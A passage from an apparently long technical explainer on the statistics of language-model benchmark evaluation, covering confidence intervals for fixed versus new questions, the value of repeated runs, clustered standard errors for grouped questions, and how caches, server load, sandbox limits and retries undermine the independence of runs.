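The correct intervals affect which models a leaderboard can separate. Zhou and colleagues ranked the models and compared each with the next one down. They resampled the 99 problems with replacement, using the same sample for both models in a pair. At the 95% level, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs, including both pairs among the top three models.

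This result applies to new problems. For the fixed benchmark, the published variances imply that nine of the 15 pairs differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. The ranking is therefore much better established for performance on these 99 problems than for programming ability.

The study's main limitation is its temperature of 0.3. Studies of repeated sampling commonly use temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, at which answers vary more, so w would probably be larger and ρ smaller. The problems were also unusually polarised. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of them, and a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would have a lower ρ. Some of the variation between runs may come from the judge, because 7.3% of runs exceeded the time limit and the running time of identical code can vary. The prompt made little difference, and the median ρ with the minimal prompt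 was 0.77.

The formulas also assume that runs on one problem are independent given p. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of dependence in the order of the requests, but they couldn't have detected from their data a fault shared by all five runs, such as a provider returning a stored answer.

### How many runs per question

For the new-question target, Miller recommends running each question often enough that w/R is much smaller than v, but no more, because nearly all the variance then comes from the questions.

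In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so v is 1/12 and w is 1/6. The variance with R runs is then (1 + 2/R)/3 times the variance with one run. Two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

In general, going from one run per question to unlimited runs reduces the variance from (v + w)/m to v/m, which is ρ times the original variance. More runs can therefore narrow the interval by at most a fraction 1 − √ρ of its one-run width.

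| Success probabilities | ρ | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 (Miller) | 0.33 | 42% |
| Beta(μ, 1 − μ) distribution (Wang) | 0.50 | 29% |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 0.64 | 20% |
| Median model on LeetCode (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.74 | 14% |

The second row comes from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which finds that this beta distribution fits the success probabilities on benchmark questions well. This distribution makes v and w equal for any average μ. Temperature may partly explain the difference between this ρ and the LeetCode figure.

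Among the LeetCode models, the gain ranged from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are limits for infinitely many runs, so the gain from five runs is somewhat smaller.

If new questions cost nothing, the best use of a fixed budget is to run as many questions as possible once each. But someone has to write a new question and check that its tests are reliable, which can cost far more than a run. Let a question cost c and a run cost g. A budget B then buys m = B/(c + Rg) questions, and the variance is

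(v + w/R) · (c + Rg) / B.

This is smallest when R = √(wc / (vg)). Using the typical LeetCode values, Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating runs is worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. Small errors in R matter little. If problems cost ten times as much again, about 16 runs would be optimal, but using five would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

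They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on such a benchmark is to estimate v and w separately. With one run per question, the results show only their sum. Two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate, though the ρ estimated from two pilot runs on half the problems differed from the other half's ρ by about 0.10 on average.

None of these ceilings apply to the fixed-benchmark target. Repetition also helps more when two models answer the same questions, because much of the question variance cancels in the difference between their scores.

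Some tests don't need repetition. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct token as the score. Miller points out that this sets w to zero. The method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final token then depends on the sampled reasoning.

### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature can reduce w by making the model give nearly the same answer every time. Miller advises against doing this unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at the lower temperature.

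Suppose a model answers each question on a true/false test with one token, and its success probabilities at temperature 1 are uniform between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likelier answer, so every p above one half becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. This reduces w to zero but triples v from 1/12 to 1/4. With a single run, the variance per question is 1/4 at both temperatures. Repeating runs can remove up to two thirds of that variance at temperature 1, but none of it at temperature 0.

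Lowering the temperature can also change the average success probability. If the success probabilities at temperature 1 are uniform between 1/3 and 1, their mean is 2/3. At temperature 0, three quarters of them become 1 and the rest become 0, so the pass rate rises to 3/4 and v grows about fivefold.

Wang measured the same shift on real questions by comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Most of the variance came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from randomness in the answers at temperature 0.8, but the total variance was similar.

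### Intervals for a fixed benchmark

To calculate a standard error for the fixed list, the evaluator has to estimate w. The estimate, ŵ, is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) over the questions, multiplied by R/(R − 1), where p̂ is the observed pass rate on each question. The factor R/(R − 1) is needed because the average alone is, in expectation, only 1 − 1/R times w. The 95% interval is then the overall pass rate plus or minus 1.96 · √(ŵ/(mR)).

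If each question is run only once, every p̂ is 0 or 1, so every p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, whatever the true values are. An evaluator can still use the ordinary binomial interval, which is, if anything, too wide.

Some evaluators instead run the whole benchmark several times and take the standard deviation of the overall scores. This estimates the same quantity but wastes most of the data. Wang simulated 100 questions with p = 0.5 and five runs each, and found that the variance estimated from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the one estimated question by question.

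For new questions, the standard deviation of the question-level pass rates, divided by √m, already includes both v and w, so the evaluator doesn't need separate values for them.

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the fixed-benchmark interval contained its target in 91.3–94.5% of data sets. Coverage was lowest for the most polarised model, which had mixed results on few problems and so provided little data for estimating w. The same interval contained the average for new problems in only 12–48% of data sets, so reporting it as a measure of general ability would be a much worse mistake than pooling.

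For a fixed benchmark, Ye constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage for the average and for other quantities, such as the share of questions a model passes at least half the time. Estimating that share by counting the questions with an observed pass rate above one half gives a biased answer, because some questions exceed one half by luck. A bootstrap built on such counts had coverage significantly below 95% in 41 of Ye's 135 simulated settings.

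Ye's method considers every mixture of success probabilities that the benchmark could contain. Each mixture implies an expected share of questions with at least one pass in n runs, with at least two passes, and so on. It also implies how much each share would vary if the evaluator repeated the runs on the same questions. The method rejects a mixture if any share on a list fixed in advance is too far from its expected value. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of the target among the mixtures that remain. Like Wilson's interval, the method calculates the variance from the value under test, but it tests a whole mixture instead of a single p.

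The variance for fixed questions can be far smaller than the variance for random draws. If half the questions have p = 0 and half have p = 1, every repetition gives the same result, but a method designed for random draws would still give an interval of nonzero width. For a mixture that Ye fitted to real maths results with 128 runs per problem, the fixed-question variance was typically about 6% of the random-draw variance.

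If the runs are independent, Ye's intervals have at least 95% coverage for any number of questions and runs. The guarantee covers all such targets at once, so an evaluator can choose the target after seeing the data.

The drawback is that the intervals are often wider. Ye compared the method with AMARI, an approximate method that handles one target at a time and was designed for random draws. Across the simulated settings, Ye's intervals were typically 31% wider with 32 runs per question, about the same width with 128, and 37% narrower with 512. On real model answers, they were wider at both 32 and 128 runs. Ye had written down a rule before the comparison for when to claim narrower intervals. The results at 128 runs didn't meet it, so the paper emphasizes coverage.

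Ye also applied the method to a small reasoning model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, using 1,060 maths problems with 128 answers each. The interval for the share of problems solved at least half the time was 57–65% for the original model and 67–72% for the further-trained version. Ye's interval for the difference between the two shares excluded zero, while AMARI's included it.

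### Which target to choose

Ye argues for treating the benchmark as fixed when the questions themselves are of interest, as when someone reports a score on a published benchmark, compares two models on it or audits a fixed collection of test items. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same questions, so differences between the questions aren't sampling noise. The same is true for a developer checking whether an update broke anything in a test suite. Treating the benchmark as fixed also requires no assumption about where the questions came from.

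Wang thinks the variation between runs is enough only in the rare cases where the specific questions are the goal, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Otherwise people use a benchmark to judge an underlying ability, and the variation from the choice of questions has to be counted too. Suppose two models answer the same 100 true/false questions, each giving the same answers on every run, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the runs would always give the same two-point lead, but hardly anyone would conclude that the second model knows more.

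On these grounds, Wang calls the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper incorrect, because they cover only variation between runs. However, the benchmark consists of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, and the intervals are appropriate for a claim about those tasks alone. They are misleading if readers take them as a measure of general skill at the command line.

Many benchmark authors do want to generalise beyond their own questions. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, follows Miller in treating its 1,000 tasks as draws from a hypothetical super-population, and adds the variance between tasks to the variance between three runs of each. But benchmark questions are seldom random draws, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not. Even their set of recent LeetCode problems included every eligible problem from one period rather than a random sample.

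This objection matters because the standard error can depend heavily on how people choose the questions. Suppose the makers of the 50-question benchmark deliberately wrote 25 easy questions and 25 hard ones. Another benchmark made the same way would also have 25 of each, so the pass rate would vary only through the runs, with a standard error of 0.0095. The figure of 0.057 assumes that the mix was random and could have been, for example, 20 easy questions and 30 hard ones.

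Neither figure accounts for a difference between the mix of questions in the test and the mix that users ask. If 70% of users' questions are of the hard kind, the model's average success probability across all their questions is 0.34, which is below the interval of 0.39 to 0.61 for new questions. Related questions, such as several about one text, are also a problem because they aren't independent draws.

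A statistical model can narrow the new-question interval, but the interval still depends on the assumption that the questions are a random sample from a wider population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind NIST's distinction between the two targets, tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It used generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a common distribution and estimate it from all the AI models' results together. When their assumptions hold, these statistical models give more precise estimates for new questions than simple averages do.

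The new-question interval is still the better default for claims about ability. It at least shows how much the score depends on which questions the benchmark includes, and a reader who doubts the sampling assumption has reason to be more uncertain about such claims. Evaluators with two or more runs per question can report both intervals from the same data. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% on the LeetCode problems, with a margin of error of 2 points for those 99 problems and 9 points for new problems like them.

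## Questions that come in related groups

The new-question margin of 9 points for GPT-4.1 assumes that the LeetCode problems are independent draws. On many benchmarks that assumption is false. The reading test DROP has about 16 questions on each passage, MGSM has each maths problem in ten languages, and SWE-bench Verified takes all 500 of its tasks from 12 code repositories. If a model misreads a passage, it will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. Its results on a few of those questions therefore partly predict its results on the rest, so each further question adds less information than one on a new passage would.

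A model's results on questions about the same passage are correlated, much like its results on repeated runs of the same question. The same design effect therefore applies, with passages as the clusters instead of questions. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every question on a passage right or every one wrong, 16 questions on that passage give only as much information as one.

Grouping matters for the new-question target, because new questions will come with new passages. It doesn't affect the fixed-benchmark target, whose passages are fixed along with its questions.

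### The clustered standard error

Suppose a reading test has three passages with ten questions each, and a model passes 18 of the 30. The overall rate of 0.6 would give 6 passes per passage, and we compare each passage's actual number of passes with that.

| Passage | Questions | Passes | Expected at 60% | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
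| C | 10 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The clustered standard error is the square root of the last total, divided by the number of questions: √18 / 30 = 0.141. The ordinary formula gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) = 0.089, so the clustered standard error is 1.6 times as large.

In general, with s for the score on one question and s̄ for the pass rate over all n questions,

clustered standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ over groups [ Σ over questions in the group (s − s̄) ]² ).

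Squaring a group's total deviation gives each question's squared deviation, plus a product for every pair of questions in the group. The squared deviations alone give the ordinary standard error. The products estimate the covariances, and they are mostly positive when a model does similarly well on questions in the same group. In the example, the squared deviations add up to 7.2 and the products to 10.8. The formula leaves out pairs from different groups because it assumes the groups are independent.

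Miller recommends this method, which comes from the social sciences, for any benchmark with grouped questions. The method allows groups to differ in size and in how strongly their questions are correlated. If the evaluator has run each question several times, adding up all the runs in a group also accounts for the correlation between runs of the same question.

### How large the correction is

In 2024 Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models of the time. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the two errors.

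| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered (points) | Ratio | Equivalent number of unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, another reading test, but its effective sample size (the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision) is only about a third as large. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and they are weakly correlated. Its ratio implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.1, compared with 0.28 for MGSM.

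A newer benchmark has a ratio close to DROP's. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) used software to turn 118 maintenance rules written by engineers into multiple-choice questions. For the 5,180 questions that ask which action to take, confidence intervals that grouped the questions by rule were 3.2 times as wide as intervals that treated them as independent. Grouping also raised the p-value for the difference between the top two models from 0.15 to 0.51.

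The paper also gives an incorrect intraclass correlation of 0.896, which would make the intervals six times as wide. A correlation that high would give a model's pass rates on different rules a standard deviation above 0.4, but De Silva and colleagues report 0.222. That standard deviation implies a correlation of about 0.2, which agrees with the ratio of 3.2. The questions then provide as much information as roughly 500 unrelated ones, rather than the 130 in the paper.

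Grouping doesn't always matter this much. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models as graders, drew 250 of its test items from 50 search topics and another 250 from 92 documents. Recomputing the intervals with the items grouped by topic and document changed none of its conclusions.

Prompts in safety tests often fall into hidden groups, because they come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. Kaur calculates that ten prompts per family with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9. With that design effect, 299 clean results give about as much information as 157 independent ones, and the upper bound on the average chance of harm over new prompts rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that using a reduced sample size in a binomial formula in this way is only a rough approximation.

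### The same number of questions from fewer sources

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* tests what happens when an evaluator draws the same number of questions from fewer groups. Its first data set, GSM-Symbolic, contains school maths problems generated from templates, and variants of a template differ in details such as names and numbers. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, with 64 attempts at each variant. The study then simulated 1,000 evaluations of each design below, always with 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty, and checked how often the interval contained the score for the whole pool.

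| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every design, while the true spread of the scores more than tripled. Its coverage started above 95% because the ordinary formula has no finite-population correction, and 100 templates are a large share of the pool.

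Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in success between problems, so a model that can solve one variant of a template can usually solve the others. Extra variants therefore add very little information. With 20 templates, going from five variants of each to ten would lower the standard deviation of the pass rate by only about 2%.

To correct the intervals, the study multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. It calculated the design effect from the intraclass correlation in a pilot, which used templates made from 15 other source questions. The pilot correlation was 0.74, so for ten variants per template the factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. This raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. On templates outside the pilot, the ordinary interval's coverage fell from 0.99 to 0.54 as the problems became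 more concentrated, while the widened interval's coverage stayed between 0.93 and 0.98 for the concentrated designs.

The second data set was the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks from one repository are much less alike than variants of one template, with a typical correlation of 0.037. Even so, taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. The 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. When all 40 came from one repository, the ordinary interval's coverage fell to 0.83, and widening the interval restored it to about 0.95.

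The correction relies on a correlation taken from other data. On SWE-bench, most systems' own correlations lay between 0.007 and 0.073, so with 20 tasks per repository, the right factor for the standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.06 to 1.55. A pilot with only six source questions could also underpredict the increase in the standard deviation by 38%. With ten templates, the widened interval for pass@16 covered the target only 76% of the time.

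### Which groups to use

The correction widens intervals for any grouping that explains differences in scores, even one that the evaluator should ignore. The same study grouped MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by subject and difficulty. When each simulated evaluation used all the problems from 12 randomly chosen groups, ordinary intervals covered the target 58% of the time, and widened intervals covered it 95% of the time. But when every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary intervals covered the target 99% of the time. The correction is needed only if chance decides which subjects and difficulty levels appear in the test.

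*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, as groups. By a conventional standard of precision, the benchmark is then too small to separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in its top ten, compared with four if the questions are treated as independent. The higher count is appropriate for claims about subjects beyond those 14. Scores would vary less between tests with the same 14 subjects in the same proportions.

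*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which studies agents that operate computer programs, keeps the list of apps fixed and resamples the scenarios within each app, then the runs within each scenario. Its intervals therefore apply to new scenarios in the same apps. Resampling only the runs would leave out the differences between scenarios and make the intervals far too narrow.

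Groups can also be nested. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from 100 original questions, so two templates may be versions of the same problem. For a claim about new original questions, it is safest to group results by the outermost level that would change in a new test, which here is the original question.

### Too few groups

When questions come in related groups, the pass rate is the sum of independent group totals divided by the number of questions, so the central limit theorem requires many groups, not just many questions. Ten templates with 100 variants each give a sample of ten groups. An evaluation with thousands of questions can therefore have the same small-sample problem as one with a handful of runs.

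The standard error also becomes unreliable, because it depends on only one number per group. If the model in the first example had passed six questions on every passage, the clustered standard error would have been zero. The standard error is also too small on average. For G groups of equal size, the estimated variance averages 1 − 1/G times the true variance, so it is a third too low with three groups and a tenth too low with ten. Pesaran and Xie (2026) prove in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* that the relative bias of standard clustered variance estimates in regressions also shrinks in proportion to 1/G.

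The usual remedy has two parts. The evaluator multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1) to remove this bias, and replaces 1.96 with a quantile of Student's t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The t-distribution resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails, which allow for the uncertainty in the estimated standard error. If the groups are equal in size and their average scores are normally distributed, the correction is exact, and the uncorrected interval's coverage is easy to calculate:

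| Groups | Coverage of the clustered interval with 1.96 | t quantile that replaces 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.26 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 2.09 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 2.02 |

For the three passages, the corrected standard error is 0.173 and the interval is 0.60 ± 0.75, which includes every possible pass rate. An interval this wide is reasonable because three passages are very little evidence about reading ability in general.

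Forty groups may still be too few for the normal approximation when several claims are made at once. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) simulated an agent evaluation with 40 groups and ten claims that should all have held together 95% of the time. With normal quantiles, all ten held 90.6–93.5% of the time. With t quantiles and the error rate divided among the claims, all ten held 96.4–97.6% of the time.

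Real groups rarely meet the conditions for the t quantile. If one repository supplies half the tasks, its total largely determines the sum, and adding small repositories does little to bring the pass rate closer to a normal distribution. Pesaran and Xie list alternatives for unequal groups, such as basing the t quantile on a smaller "effective" number of groups, or using the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each group left out in turn. Their own bias correction can produce a negative variance when very few groups are on one side of a comparison. Pass rates near 0% or 100% cause the same problems here as for the Wald interval.

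### Why resampling fails

Resampling whole groups to avoid these assumptions is unreliable when a test has few groups, because the bootstrap can only draw from those groups. With 40 SWE-bench tasks, the resampled intervals had coverage of 0.91 when the tasks came from eight repositories, 0.82 for four, 0.53 for two and 0.00 for one.

With two repositories, a quarter of the resamples contain only the first and a quarter only the second, so the 95% interval runs from one repository's pass rate to the other's. It contains the target only if one rate is below the target and the other above it, which happens about half the time. With a single repository, every resample is identical and the interval has no width.

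### Modelling the groups

Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered standard error on simulated data in which each group of questions had its own success probability. In small data sets, both the ordinary and the clustered normal intervals contained the overall success probability less often than intended. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups came close to the intended rate at every data set size.

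That model is hierarchical, meaning that it describes the groups and the questions inside them at separate levels. The overall success probability has a uniform prior. Each group's success probability comes from a beta distribution centred on the overall one, and a parameter, d, controls how closely the groups cluster around it. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d). A computer can fit the model in well under a second. It draws 10,000 pairs of values for the overall probability and d from their priors, and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of passes in every group. It then resamples the pairs according to those weights and takes the middle 95% of the overall probabilities.

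Like the simulations without groups, this test favoured the Bayesian model. The model's coverage again stayed accurate when the overall success probability didn't match the uniform prior, but Bowyer and colleagues kept the beta distribution for the groups and the prior for d in those checks. The results therefore don't show how well the model works when real groups vary in some other way. The prior for d matters most when there are few groups. A single group contains almost no information about how much groups differ, so the prior largely determines the width of the interval.

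Mixed models don't need a prior, but they require similar care. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) notes that a simple mixed model assumes the same correlation for every pair of questions within a group. When the groups differed only weakly, the fitting software sometimes estimated the variance between them as exactly zero, as if the questions were not grouped. In simulations with 250 groups, where the clustered standard error should be reliable, it was 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one. An evaluator whose mixed model gives zero variance between groups can therefore check that result against the clustered formula.

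When a test includes only one or two repositories, the most useful information comes from outside the test. On SWE-bench, the published results of three earlier systems were enough to predict the effect of using two repositories, with a median error of 1%. An evaluator without such data can still report an interval for the repositories tested, but has no sound basis for an interval that covers other repositories.

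## When runs of the same prompt are not independent

Questions from one repository are correlated because they share a codebase. Runs of one prompt have far more in common, but the binomial formula only requires them to be independent *given p*, the pass rate for that prompt.

An evaluator who controls the experiment can guarantee that runs are independent and have the same chance of passing. Suppose the evaluator hosts the model, keeps the weights, prompt and settings fixed, draws fresh random numbers for every run, carries no memory between runs and marks every answer by the same rule. The result of run i is then f(U_i), where U_i is the set of random numbers used in that run and f is the same function for every run. Because the random numbers are independent between runs, the results are too, and each run has the same probability p of passing.

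In most evaluations the result also depends on surroundings that the evaluator doesn't control, such as how busy a server is or how much memory a machine has left. The result is then f(U_i, E_i), with E_i for the surroundings, and the damage depends on how they vary:

- Surroundings that are identical for every run can change p, but they leave the runs independent.
- If each run gets its own random surroundings, independently of the others, the count is still binomial, and p is an average over the surroundings.
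- If several runs share surroundings that vary at random from group to group, their results are correlated and the binomial standard error is too small.

### A batch that fails as a whole

Suppose an evaluator runs one coding task 1,000 times in ten batches of 100. Each batch has its own sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model's code runs. In a working sandbox, each run passes with probability 0.9, but one sandbox in ten is broken, and all 100 runs in it fail.

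The overall success probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the binomial standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 1000) = 0.012. The correct one has to include the luck of the sandboxes. A batch's success probability is 0.9 nine times in ten and otherwise 0, which gives it a variance of 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729. The randomness of the 100 runs adds only 0.0008. For the average of ten batches,

standard error = √((0.0729 + 0.0008) / 10) = 0.086.

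This is seven times the binomial figure, and the 1,000 runs are worth about 21 independent ones.

The pass rate is not normally distributed here either. In 35% of experiments no batch fails, in 39% one does and in 19% two do, so the pass rate is usually near 0.90, 0.81 or 0.72 and almost never in between. The pooled 95% interval contains the true pass rate, 0.81, only when exactly one batch fails, so its coverage is 38%. Treating the batches as ten groups, with a t quantile, raises the coverage to about 65%. Coverage can't go much higher, because in the 35% of experiments where no batch fails, the data contain no sign that one could.

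Smaller batches greatly reduce the standard error. It would be 0.028 with 100 sandboxes and ten runs in each. With a new sandbox for every run, it would be 0.012 and the binomial formula would be right.

Suppose instead that nothing breaks but p falls steadily from 0.98 to 0.82 over the 1,000 runs, regardless of the results. The runs are then independent but have unequal success probabilities. As with questions on a fixed list, this makes the binomial standard error slightly too large, at 0.0095 instead of 0.0094. The pass rate of about 0.90 is a precise estimate of the average p during the experiment, but it overstates the next run's success probability, which is about 0.82.

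The two examples are more alike than they seem. Given which sandboxes broke, the runs in the first example are also independent, and they give a precise estimate of the average over those ten sandboxes. The larger standard error applies to claims about other sandboxes. Similarly, if the drift would differ next month, it adds variance to any estimate for a typical month.

### Repeated seeds and stored answers

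A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program draws. If an evaluator uses seeds 1 to 100 in each of ten batches, and the software is otherwise deterministic, every batch reproduces the first. The repetition doesn't change the average pass rate, but the 1,000 runs provide only as much information as 100, so the binomial standard error calculated from 1,000 runs is too small by a factor of √10.

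A cache can do more damage if it stores one answer per prompt and returns it whenever the prompt comes up again. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes this common design, which the popular LangChain framework uses. With such a cache, a thousand runs of a prompt give only one independent answer, so the pass rate is 0 or 1, the estimated standard error is zero, and pass@k is no higher than pass@1.

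Partial caching is harder to notice. If each request has a probability c of receiving the same stored answer, two runs both receive it with probability c², so the correlation between runs is c². When c is 10%, the correlation is only 0.01, but 1,000 runs estimate the pass rate only as precisely as 91 independent runs would.

Caches save money and make experiments reproducible, so Dai and colleagues keep them. Their software lets a programmer specify where answers should repeat and where they must be new. In a test on a tool that repairs ambiguous programming problems, replaying the stored answers cut the cost of a second run from $1.10 to nothing. Such a replay confirms that the analysis code works but adds no information about the model.

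Prefix caching, a different technique, is mostly harmless because the provider reuses the intermediate calculations for a prompt it has already processed but still draws a new answer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study that identifies models from the first token of their answers, recorded prompt-cache hits on 13.4% of requests and still treats its repeated runs as independent. It also checked for stored answers, which should come back almost instantly. In 2,040 cases a model gave the same answer every time at temperature 1, but only 14 of these were also unusually fast, and none was close to instant.

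### Server load at temperature 0

At temperature 0 a model draws no random numbers, so U has no effect and only the surroundings vary. Thinking Machines requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a Qwen3 model at this setting and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

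After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the server's load no longer affected the rounding, all 1,000 answers were the same. On a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds to finish a job that took the standard software 26 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for another serving program. Its 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode.

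The variation at temperature 0 is therefore a poor substitute for independent sampling. Most matrix software gives the same result at every position in a batch, so identical requests that the server processes together will probably get identical answers. The success probability, p, is then a probability over states of the server. Load can affect both p and the variance, so p may be different at night. The server's state matters much less at higher temperatures, because the fresh random numbers in each run usually outweigh the rounding differences.

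### Changes behind the interface

Most evaluators reach a model through a provider's interface and can't see what runs behind it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak on 31 August, after a routine load-balancing change. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software overlook the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

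The misrouting shows how one fault can change p alone or both p and the variance. Suppose a model has p = 0.9 on the right servers and 0.7 on the wrong ones, and 16% of requests are misrouted. If each request is misrouted independently, the number of passes is binomial with p = 0.868. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to follow the first to the wrong server. If whole batches of 100 runs had been misrouted together, the average pass rate would still be 0.868, but the correct standard error would be 2.4 times the binomial one.

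Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day.

The software around a model can change too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three product changes in March and April 2026 that made the coding tool Claude Code worse while the model's weights stayed the same. Each change affected a different share of users over a different period, so someone who tested Claude Code in February and again in April tested two different systems.

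*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) investigated how often such changes happen by monitoring 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which users send requests) every hour for more than four months. It compared the probabilities that each endpoint reported for a single token, and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. One provider, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. A shift in token probabilities doesn't have to alter the pass rate p, so these figures don't measure how often it changes by an amount that matters.

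### Sandboxes and time limits

An agent depends on its computing environment more than a model that only answers questions does. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which engineers varied only the computing resources and kept the model, tasks and agent software fixed.

| Resources per task | Runs ending in an infrastructure error |
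|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% |
| Up to three times the amount | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

The score rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest resource limits to the loosest. Tripling the resources removed most errors but did not significantly change the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Loosening the limits further reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4, because agents could then install large software packages or run heavy tests. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points.

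Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations says that runs which fail because of the same limitation, such as too little memory, "are not independent". That depends on whether the limitation varies. A memory cap that applies equally to every run makes the task harder and lowers p, but the runs can still be independent. If the runs share one machine, one run can use up the memory and crash the others, which makes their results correlated.

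Time limits can also make runs dependent, because a slow server temporarily lowers p by making every run in that hour more likely to time out. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method of testing with generous resources to set the limits for version 4.0, and now allows eight hours for every task. The strongest models rarely or never reach the limit, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does.

### Leftovers, retries and dropped runs

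Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage from earlier attempts because the evaluators hadn't cleared the git history, the record of changes to the code. This kind of fault changes both p and the variance of the number of passes. Suppose a model has p = 0.2 on a task until its first pass, after which later runs can find the solution and pass with probability 0.9. Over 20 runs, the average pass rate is 0.73. The standard deviation of the number of passes is 4.0, twice what the binomial formula gives for that pass rate, because the number of passes depends heavily on how early the first one comes.

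Retries usually leave the recorded results independent and change only the probability of success. If an evaluator reruns every failed attempt once and keeps the better result, that probability goes from p to 1 − (1 − p)², which is pass@2. The number of recorded successes is still binomial, but a model with p = 0.6 appears to have a pass rate of 0.84.

Dropping crashed runs is more defensible, and its effect depends on why they crashed. If crashes happen at random, dropping them shrinks the sample but leaves p unchanged. But if a model passes 60% of its runs and crashes on another 5.8%, all of which would have failed anyway, dropping the crashes raises the score to 63.7%. Rerunning each crashed attempt until it finishes has the same effect on average.

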